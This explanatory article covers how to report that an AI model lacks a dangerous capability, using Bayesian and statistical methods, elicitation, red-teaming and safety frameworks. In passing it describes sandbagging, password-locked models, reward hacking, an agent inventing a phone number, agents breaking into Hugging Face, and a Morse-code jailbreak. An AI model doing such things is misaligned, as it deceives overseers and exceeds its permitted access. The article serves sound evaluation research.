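# How to report that an AI model cannot do something: capability upper bounds and negative results

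## What does it mean to say that an AI model cannot do something?

AI developers test their models before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Government institutes and independent groups run similar tests. Many of these tests end in a negative finding, meaning the model did not show the ability. Officials, journalists and the developer's managers then want to know whether the model is too weak to be dangerous. A negative finding can establish that only under certain conditions, because a different prompt, better tools or more attempts might have changed the outcome. Reporting one therefore requires both sound evidence and careful wording, especially when using the word "cannot".

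Take an invented test. An evaluator builds a simulated network of a small company, with a payroll file on an inner server. The model gets a command line, a short instruction and two hours. It makes twenty attempts and never reaches the file. The evaluator writes: "The model cannot break into a company network." That sentence could mean any of four things, here in order from weakest to strongest:

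1. The model failed in this test.
2. Its success rate on break-ins of this kind, with this set-up, is below a stated figure, say 5 percent.
3. No user with stated skills, tools and budget (say, a computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month to spend) could get it to break into such a network.
4. It lacks the ability, however anyone prompts it or trains it.

These are, in order, a test result, a rate claim, a user claim and an absolute claim. Each is a stronger claim than the one before it, and the log of twenty attempts supports less of it.

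### Ability, behaviour and set-up

A capability is what a model can do with a good set-up and good prompts, while a propensity is what it tends to do. These can easily differ, and philosophers had worked on the same problem in people long before language models existed. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room, but that is a failure of performance, and he still has the competence to tell them apart.

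On the notion of ability that Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the way the software picks each next word. Now deny the sentence, and "some" turns into "every":

- Able: for at least one set of conditions B, the model reliably succeeds in B.
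- Unable: for every set of conditions B, the model does not reliably succeed in B.

The evaluator in the invented test tried one B. A success would have given a lower bound, a level the model has been shown to reach. An upper bound is a level the model's ability is claimed not to exceed, and supporting that claim requires an argument about every untried condition.

Taken literally, the practitioners' notion counts models as able too easily. Almost any model would "succeed" at the break-in if the prompt already contained every command needed. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a clause about trying. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. They do not assume that models have intentions, and they suggest a behavioural check. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change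 when a number changes but not when the question is rephrased. A model that copies an answer out of the prompt fails this check.

The same clause also covers refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines has not attempted the task. Harding and Sharadin's protocol therefore discards refusals before scoring. If fourteen of the twenty runs in the invented test ended in a refusal, the evaluator has six failures to report. They argue that this kind of safety training mostly changes how often a model tries, and does not change how well it performs when it does. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from few genuine attempts.

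Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques. Evaluators write prompts that break a task into steps, connect the model to a command line or the internet, generate several answers and keep the best, or put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting over many steps. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

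A scaffold also raises the question of what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin usually treat the scaffold as a background condition, so a failure with a poor scaffold is weak evidence about the model itself. The same applies to external content filters. A product with a perfect filter could not produce malware, even if the model behind it could. A claim that the product cannot do something may therefore be true when the same claim about the model is false. The difference matters once someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

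How reliable a model needs to be depends partly on whether its user can retry. Suppose the model breaks into the network once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. A user who makes a hundred attempts then has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This unreliable ability is good enough for a user who can easily retry and recognise success, but not for an intruder whom a defender would lock out after the first mistake. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability vary with the ability in question, and a report has to choose a level and state it.

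### What evidence each meaning needs

A test result needs a record of the attempts and some assurance that the test worked. If a simulated server used in the test was unreachable, for example, the model's failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large developers in the forum, advises evaluators to distinguish easily fixable problems, such as poor prompting or faulty tools, from more fundamental limits.

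To support a rate claim, the evaluator needs enough attempts. Twenty is few, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail twenty in a row about one time in eight. The tasks must also represent those the claim covers. Testing Kevin on Yuan dynasty vases is evidence of how well he can spot Ming forgeries only if the two tasks are similar enough, and one simulated company is a small sample of company networks. Even a well-supported rate applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

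User claims take far more work, because the evaluator has to stand in for absent users. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the steps for claims about cyberattacks. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.) They begin with a threat actor, a route to harm and a target, for instance a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. From this they derive proxy tasks, mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system. They then measure the model on those tasks in several set-ups. The results should show that the model does not raise the non-expert to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

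Each step depends on an assumption that the test itself does not check, such as that the scenarios cover the easiest ways to do harm, or that the exercises resemble real attacks. *Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper on how developers can justify the safety of their systems, lists the premises of a full argument from inability. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at those tasks). Fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability. The evaluators must be about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies, and the model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Evaluators can measure the first premise with a test, but the other three are matters of judgement.

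The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators' effort should match what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Even people with few resources can often get around refusals with trick prompts or basic fine-tuning, so it recommends testing versions of the model with reduced safety restrictions. It also notes that an adversary can combine two models, one good at ideas and another at carrying them out, when neither would pass the test alone. The stated user's "tools" therefore have to include other AI models, and evaluators who test one model at a time can easily miss this.

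A person may also be able to do things with a model that the model cannot do alone. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it by itself. In the invented test the model worked alone. Perhaps it would have helped the computer science graduate through the two steps she did not understand, and she could have done the rest. A user claim that covers such help needs either an uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model on the same task, or an argument that the solo test is a good enough substitute.

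Absolute claims need a different kind of evidence, which is knowledge of how the system works. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an example it calls trivial: from the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, one can conclude without running a test that it cannot process audio. No comparable argument from design is available for broad skills such as hacking in a general-purpose model with command-line access.

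The words "or trains it" raise a separate problem. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. If the claim allows unlimited training, then, it is no longer about the original model. If it limits training, it becomes a user claim with a generous budget. When a very small amount of fine-tuning brings out an ability, Harding and Sharadin take that as indirect evidence that the model already had it.

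Absolute wording still appears in safety claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system lacks the ability to do serious harm, "regardless of how it is modified or used", and pairs it with training that makes the system refuse disallowed requests. Refusals are evidence of propensity, so they cannot support a claim about every possible modification, especially since further training is a well-known way to remove them.

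### Why the user claim matters most

Many large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The core of a framework is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model.

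Several important thresholds specify who is using the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for AI systems that can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another, for novel weapons, covers systems that a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, could use in place of world-leading specialists. Saying that a model falls short of such a threshold is a user claim, however the report words it. A test result or a rate claim is too weak to establish this. An absolute claim would establish it, but is stronger than the decision requires and impossible to prove.

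A finding that a model cannot do something can affect whether its developer deploys it and which safeguards it needs. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model under its existing, lighter safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

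OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattack abilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical, the level above High, for its next model, Astra. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached that level, but being unable to rule it out was enough for the company to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes further steps, which the company attributes both to Astra and to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with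 tools, and it estimates that its monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company believed by 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* that OpenAI then released a version limited to defensive uses, with advanced functions to open in stages through a programme for defenders.

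Goemans and colleagues say that a developer that can no longer argue from inability can instead argue either that existing safeguards prevent the harm or that the model will consistently behave well even though it could do otherwise. Both arguments are harder to make because they need evidence about safeguards or behaviour that a convincing "cannot" would have made unnecessary, so developers have a motive to say "cannot" when their evidence doesn't support it.

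The user claim does not fit every threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks covers a model that works without human intervention, so the user only types in a goal. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage without any user, and there the claim must cover whatever tools and access the system has. Another of its thresholds concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met on the basis of the future models it expected, a day after a document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, because the declaration was about the company's trajectory rather than a single model.

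Thresholds are also not always strictly binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.4 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Release decisions also depend on factors other than thresholds. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

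Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks define many thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition, so outsiders can check little when a developer says that its model falls below a threshold. California's SB-53 nevertheless requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

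## Why is an ability easier to show than to rule out?

Suppose the model in the invented test reaches the payroll file on its twenty-first attempt. The evaluator now knows there is at least one way to get the model to break in, and no later failure will change that. The twenty earlier failures could not make the evaluator as sure that the model cannot break in, because that claim also covers set-ups nobody has tried.

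Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace of AI evaluation that tests can only set a lower bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the argument at length in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that a success conclusively establishes a lower bound, but that upper bounds are out of reach because there are "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited". When a model fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or she failed to elicit it.

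In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security flaws. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. An upper bound of 5 percent would have been proved far too low within months.

Models can also learn from material in the prompt. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a textbook from a French AI safety centre, describes how Google DeepMind researchers gave the model Gemini a grammar book and dictionary of Kalamang, a language with about 100 speakers. Gemini could then translate from Kalamang, although its training data had almost certainly contained none. A test without the books would have recorded a failure, which would have been correct for that set-up. Barnett and Thiergart worry that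 a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task may look safe but still learn the skills it lacks while doing the task.

Some prompts go untried because they are too strange for any evaluator to think of. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities, mentions an AI system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The statement concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

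The problem persists in newer models. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models audited small neural networks that make clinical predictions. When the researchers allowed only one reply, the model could not ask about open choices, as it preferred to do, and instead argued that the task was impossible. A more explicit instruction stopped these refusals but did not help the model recover the relationships that the researchers had planted in the networks, so the protocol explains only part of the failure.

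### When a failure counts as evidence

Failures can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks around it is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. More generally, failing to find something is evidence against a hypothesis when finding it would be more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Someone who never looked outside, or whose friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks, has no evidence either way.

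For an AI test, the hypothesis is that the model has the ability, in the sense the report gives to that word. Let *p* be the probability the evaluator gave this before the test, and let *d* be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the test would have brought the ability out if the model had it. Assume for now that a model without the ability never passes. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(able, given failure) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

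If *p* is 50 percent and *d* is 90 percent, the result is 0.05 / 0.55, so the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If *d* is 20 percent, the result is 0.40 / 0.90, so the probability falls only to about 44 percent. In both cases, the published finding would be that the model failed.

The starting probability matters too:

| Before the test | After failing, *d* = 90% | After failing, *d* = 20% |
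|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 9% | 44% |
| 90% | 47% | 88% |

An evaluator may have good reason to be 90 percent sure that a model has an ability before testing it, for instance if a slightly weaker model has already succeeded. If the model then fails a good test, the odds that it has the ability are still close to even.

Changing the set-up of a weak test usually helps more than repeating it. If *d* is low because the scaffold is bad, ten more runs with that scaffold will fail for the same reason as the first. But ten different tests that each have a 20 percent chance of detecting the ability, and that miss for unrelated reasons, would together have an 89 percent chance.

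Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the AI counterpart of the friend who covers up the tracks. Mahran proves that a model which draws every distinction a weaker model draws could in principle reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly, in which case no behavioural test could tell the two apart (*d* would be zero). The proof shows that such an imitation exists, but not whether any real model could work it out. Still, anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was not sandbagging.

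### Finding out how good the test is

So the strength of a negative finding depends heavily on *d*, which evaluators cannot work out from the failed test. Palaeontologists once misjudged their equivalent of *d* when they took the lack of later fossils to mean that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* recounts that a living one was caught off South Africa in 1938.

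Brewer also describes a more careful argument by the geologist Robert Stern. Rocks that Stern takes as signs of plate tectonics are missing from a long stretch of the Earth's middle history. Evidence of plate tectonics survives from before and after that stretch, so Stern infers that evidence from the middle would also have survived erosion, and that the plates had largely stopped moving. This inference fails if something peculiar to the middle period destroyed the evidence.

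A positive control applies the same reasoning to an AI test. The evaluator runs the test, with the same prompts, tools and time limit, on models known to have the ability. If nine in ten of them show the ability, that suggests a *d* of about 90 percent, provided the model under test resembles the controls. A person who completes the task is a weaker control, because their success shows that the simulated server was reachable and the task solvable, but not that the scaffold would have let a capable model succeed.

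It can be hard to find a model known to have the ability, so researchers sometimes make one. They train a capable model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, and a second team then tries to recover the ability without the password. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats such exercises as stress tests of the elicitation method and lists their limits. These models are designed to underperform, and a model that underperforms for some other reason might respond differently to elicitation. Also, researchers can hide only an ability they have already seen, so the exercise cannot show whether the method would find one that nobody has ever brought out.

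*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports good results from training-based elicitation on password-locked models but warns that these models may be unusually easy to elicit. The study had ten specially built models and one team looking for the hidden abilities, which its limitations section describes as too few to estimate detection rates. If a team had caught nine of the ten, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. For most dangerous abilities, *d* is therefore at best a rough estimate, and an evaluator who quotes 90 percent should be able to name the controls that support it.

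Brewer would still count failures as evidence even where *d* is low. He defends geologists who treat missing rocks as evidence because this pushes them to examine their assumptions about how rocks form and survive. His argument seems right about research. A failure gives an evaluator a reason to look into why the model failed, but hardly a reason to drop a safeguard.

### Bounding what particular people could do

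The main reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that an upper bound can be useful without covering every possible condition. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, meaning a number that particular models will not exceed on a chosen measure of risk in a particular deployment. In one of its examples, a company lets an AI model write code and fears that the model will insert backdoors, which are hidden ways into the finished software.

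1. **Risk metric.** The developer chooses what to bound, here a measure based on the number of backdoors the model inserts over the whole deployment.
2. **Proxy task.** Researchers write programming problems in which the model tries to get backdoors past a monitor.
3. **Elicitation.** A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. **Extrapolation.** The researchers use statistics and game theory to estimate, conservatively, how many backdoors the real deployment would contain.

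Any of these steps can fail, but the upper bound comes mainly from elicitation, where evaluators test a stand-in for someone they cannot test directly. Redwood Research calls the stand-in a "bounding adversary", and it must be at least as dangerous as whoever it replaces. For human attackers, evaluators can check this with a fairly ordinary comparison of labour and skills. Redwood Research's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is larger than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably more skilled individually. If the contractors cannot get the model to do something, the terrorists probably cannot either.

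Three professional penetration testers with $50,000 and two months would be a reasonable bounding adversary for the computer science graduate with $10,000 and a month. If they fail to break in with the model's help, that is little evidence about what the model could do in the best possible hands. But it is good evidence about what she could do with it, because if she could have managed the break-in, they very probably would have. Comparing their skills with hers is in effect a way to argue that *d* is high when the hypothesis is about her rather than about everyone.

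Barnett and Thiergart accept more of this reply than their headline suggests. They write that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, and that a team that outperforms the attackers could in principle assess the risk. But they deny that evaluators were meeting this condition in 2024. They thought it extremely likely that evaluations then missed important routes to harm or elicited too little of the models' capability. They expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state, whose abilities are classified, so outsiders cannot properly compare evaluators with it. On this evidence, the reply works for thresholds about undergraduates if the red team is good, but much less well for thresholds about well-resourced teams.

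The number of attempts matters as well as skill. METR (2024), an independent group that tests AI models, notes that a widely deployed model may face users who try many different approaches. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 unlocks an ability and people find such prompts only by chance. A red team that tries 1,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while a million tries by the public would find one about a hundred times. This example is simplified, because skilled teams and some users don't search at random.

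The bound weakens when a model's weights are public. Evaluators can normally do things that outsiders can't, such as fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. Once anyone can download the weights, attackers can do these things too, which Barnett and Thiergart say puts them in essentially the same position as the evaluators. The same is true of anyone who has a stolen copy.

A negative result can also become outdated. A red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it may well outperform him on the day of the test, but attackers can also use research published later. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can rerun the test when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if the result is bad, but it cannot restrict access to copies on other people's computers. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a bounding adversary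 for "the entirety of the ML research community", which is roughly the group that can work on an open model.

Comparing the red team's skills with users' skills also doesn't help with harm that a model might do by itself, because then there is no user. Barnett and Thiergart think a misaligned system might use abilities that its evaluators never discovered. Redwood Research treats this as a separate and harder problem, partly because models can work in ways people would not. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to copy human demonstrations could therefore perform below its real ability, even if it isn't underperforming deliberately.

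### When a success is not what it seems

Barnett and Thiergart slightly overstate the case when they call a success conclusive. An evaluator who sees the model reach the payroll file has not yet shown that it got there by breaking into a network. The model might have memorised the solution, or found the password in a log that an engineer left behind.

The Bayesian calculation above assumed that a model without the ability never passes. If such a model instead passes one time in ten by some shortcut, and a capable one passes nine times in ten, a success raises an evaluator's confidence that the model has the ability from 50 to 90 percent. But if she started at 10 percent, it raises her confidence only to 50 percent, so a surprising success is worth checking before anyone announces it.

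*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a result can overstate ability. Test questions often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. Agents that run without supervision commonly reward hack, which means they get the score without doing the task. A model with access to the open internet may look up the answer. When people step in to help, it can be hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model.

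Their own experiment illustrates the last of these. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. But a person had to step in once, after the agent lost track of where it had stored some credentials, and the logs showed that it had also made up a phone number for the review. The agent therefore did publish an app, but not unaided, and readers know this only because the researchers documented the intervention.

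A negative control, which is a case where there is nothing to find, guards against some of these errors because any apparent success must be false. *Computation, not weight access* included networks with no planted relationship for this reason, and it recommends checking any change in elicitation against such controls. In the break-in test, the evaluator could remove the payroll file and see whether the model still reports having read it.

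These checks are much easier than the ones a negative finding needs. The evaluator has only one run to explain. She can read its log, search for leaked answers and try the model on a fresh network. For the twenty failures, she would have to consider set-ups that nobody has tried. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot. This difference in difficulty is probably one reason.

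Even a genuine success does not show how often the model would repeat it. Kapoor and colleagues say that a one-off result may show that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt, and they recommend reporting success rates for a given budget or number of tries where possible. They call the search for an agent's best performance "upper-bound" elicitation, a term that can mislead because the search finds a lower bound on the agent's ability.

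## What does it prove if a model fails every attempt?

Suppose the model in the invented test tries fifty times to reach the payroll file and fails every time. Its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate, the share of attempts that would succeed in a very long run with the same set-up, could be higher. A short calculation shows how much higher.

If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

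(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all fifty attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 5.8 percent. A model with a higher rate would fail fifty times in a row less than one time in twenty. The "95 percent" describes how reliable the method is over many uses, so an evaluator who applied it to many models would set the bound too low for at most about one in twenty. The bound does not mean that this model's rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 5.8 percent.

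Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave a shortcut in their 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives 6 percent for fifty attempts. It is close even for twenty attempts, where it gives 15 percent and the exact bound is 14 percent.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Their paper covered published series of appendix and gall bladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper bound for such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, so a perfect record over a couple of dozen patients was almost no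 evidence of safety.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound | Chance of a success in 20 more tries, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

A model whose success rate equals the 5.8 percent bound would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one success in its next twenty tries. *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* (Iwasaki and Yoshida, 2005) likewise notes that after no events among *n* patients, it would be quite possible to see three among the next *n*.

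The 70 percent is a worst case, though, and a report should not present it as a forecast. A forecast averages over all the success rates the model might have, so it requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, the chance of a success in the next twenty tries is 28 percent. Under another common "neutral" assumption, the Jeffreys prior, it is 15 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such assumptions give very different answers when the count is zero, and recommends using what the analyst already knows. In its example, a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients,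 and if the analyst starts by expecting the new one to be similar, the 95 percent bound is 0.11 percent.

They also warn that a cautious bound can mislead when someone reuses it. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the false positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent. Using their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3 percent, so the "conservative" figure understated the danger. Something similar could happen with AI models. If an evaluator records an upper bound of 5.8 percent as the old model's success rate, a new model that succeeds 6 percent of the time will look like no progress, although the old rate may have been close to zero.

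### Testing a rate against a set level

Policies usually depend on whether a model's success rate is below a particular level, such as 5 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a one-sided test. The starting hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above the level, *p*₀. The evaluator may claim that the rate is below *p*₀ only if so few successes would be unlikely under that hypothesis. Someone has to choose *p*₀ before the test, much as researchers fix an equivalence margin before a drug trial.

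When every attempt fails, the p-value is (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, where *p*₀ is the success rate the evaluator wants to rule out and *n* is the number of attempts. For a success rate of 5 percent, fifty failures give 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard for significance. The evaluator needs 59 failures to claim a rate below 5 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. The original test had only twenty attempts, and even twenty failures give a p-value of 36 percent, so it could not have supported the claim that the rate is below 5 percent.

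A test should also have a good chance of clearing a model that deserves it, which is what statistical power means here. Suppose the true rate is 1 percent, well below the 5 percent level. In 59 attempts such a model will still succeed at least once 45 percent of the time, and a rule that demands a perfect record would then refuse to clear it. A longer test can allow a few successes:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% |
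|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The evaluator has to pick a row before she starts. If she plans 59 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 93, she gives herself a second chance to clear the model. If the model's true success rate is exactly 5 percent, this raises the probability of wrongly clearing it from about 5 percent to 7.5 percent.

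Sequential testing lets her look at the results as they come in without this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In the form given by *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), the evaluator keeps a running score that compares a worrying rate *p*₀ with a low rate *p*₁. After *n* attempts and *S* successes the score is:

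*S* · ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *S*) · ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]

With *p*₀ at 5 percent and *p*₁ at 1 percent, each failure adds 0.041 to the score and each success subtracts 1.61, so one success cancels about 39 failures. Suppose we allow a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model whose true success rate is 5 percent, and a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting one whose true rate is 1 percent. The test then clears the model if the score reaches 2.89 and rejects it if the score falls to −2.25. A model that fails every attempt is cleared at the 71st, while two successes in the first 25 attempts lead to rejection. If the true rate is 1 percent, the test takes roughly 100 attempts on average, compared with 153 for the fixed test in the last row of the table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent.

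Testing many abilities creates more chances for error. If a model has a 5 percent success rate on each of ten dangerous abilities, an evaluator who runs 59 attempts on each has about a 40 percent chance of wrongly concluding that at least one of the rates is below 5 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of abilities, so each test is allowed only a 0.5 percent chance of error, which requires 104 straight failures. The Simes correction sorts the p-values and compares them with progressively looser limits. It is less strict, but in its original form it shows only that at least one of the ten rates is below 5 percent.

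A report whose only claim is that all ten rates are low needs no correction for multiple tests, because if any rate is actually too high, the test for that ability will wrongly pass it at most one time in twenty. A report that lists which abilities passed and which did not makes separate claims, so it does need the correction.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the levels implied by the policy claims that accompanied them.

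### How far should a clean result move anyone?

An upper bound does not tell a reader how much to change her mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for tests of harmful outputs, in which evaluators send a model a set of dangerous requests and count the replies that a judge scores as harmful. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is *p* and that it is only half of that. After *n* prompts with no harmful reply, the likelihood ratio is:

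[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

When a model fails every attempt, two possible success rates can be compared by dividing the probability of that result at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 means the test changed almost nothing. For example, AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model fails on all 520 and the two rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the ratio is 0.07, and the odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the ratio is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

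If there had been exactly one harmful reply, the ratio at 0.1 percent would have been 1.54, which moves the odds further than a clean result does, and in the opposite direction. Kaur finds that the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 percent. The clean result is stronger only above that rate. That rate is proportional to 1/*n*, so a larger benchmark makes a clean result worth citing for rarer harms.

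Kaur's finding that a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure when the higher rate is 1 percent is easy to misread, because both results are evidence for the lower rate. One harmful reply in 520 favours the lower rate whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27 percent, since the higher rate then predicts more than one. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. On the separate question of whether any elicitation can make a model produce an output, Kaur too counts one reproduced harmful reply as strong evidence and a clean result of any size as almost none.

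The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for each strength of claim, which Kaur sets out as a "claims ladder". Its columns are best read as the harm rate that the evaluator wants to rule out:

| Claim after a clean result | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds on the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
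| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The third row repeats the zero-success bound. The rows about odds need so many prompts partly because the two rates are close together. If the alternative were a model that never produced harmful output, about half as many prompts would be enough.

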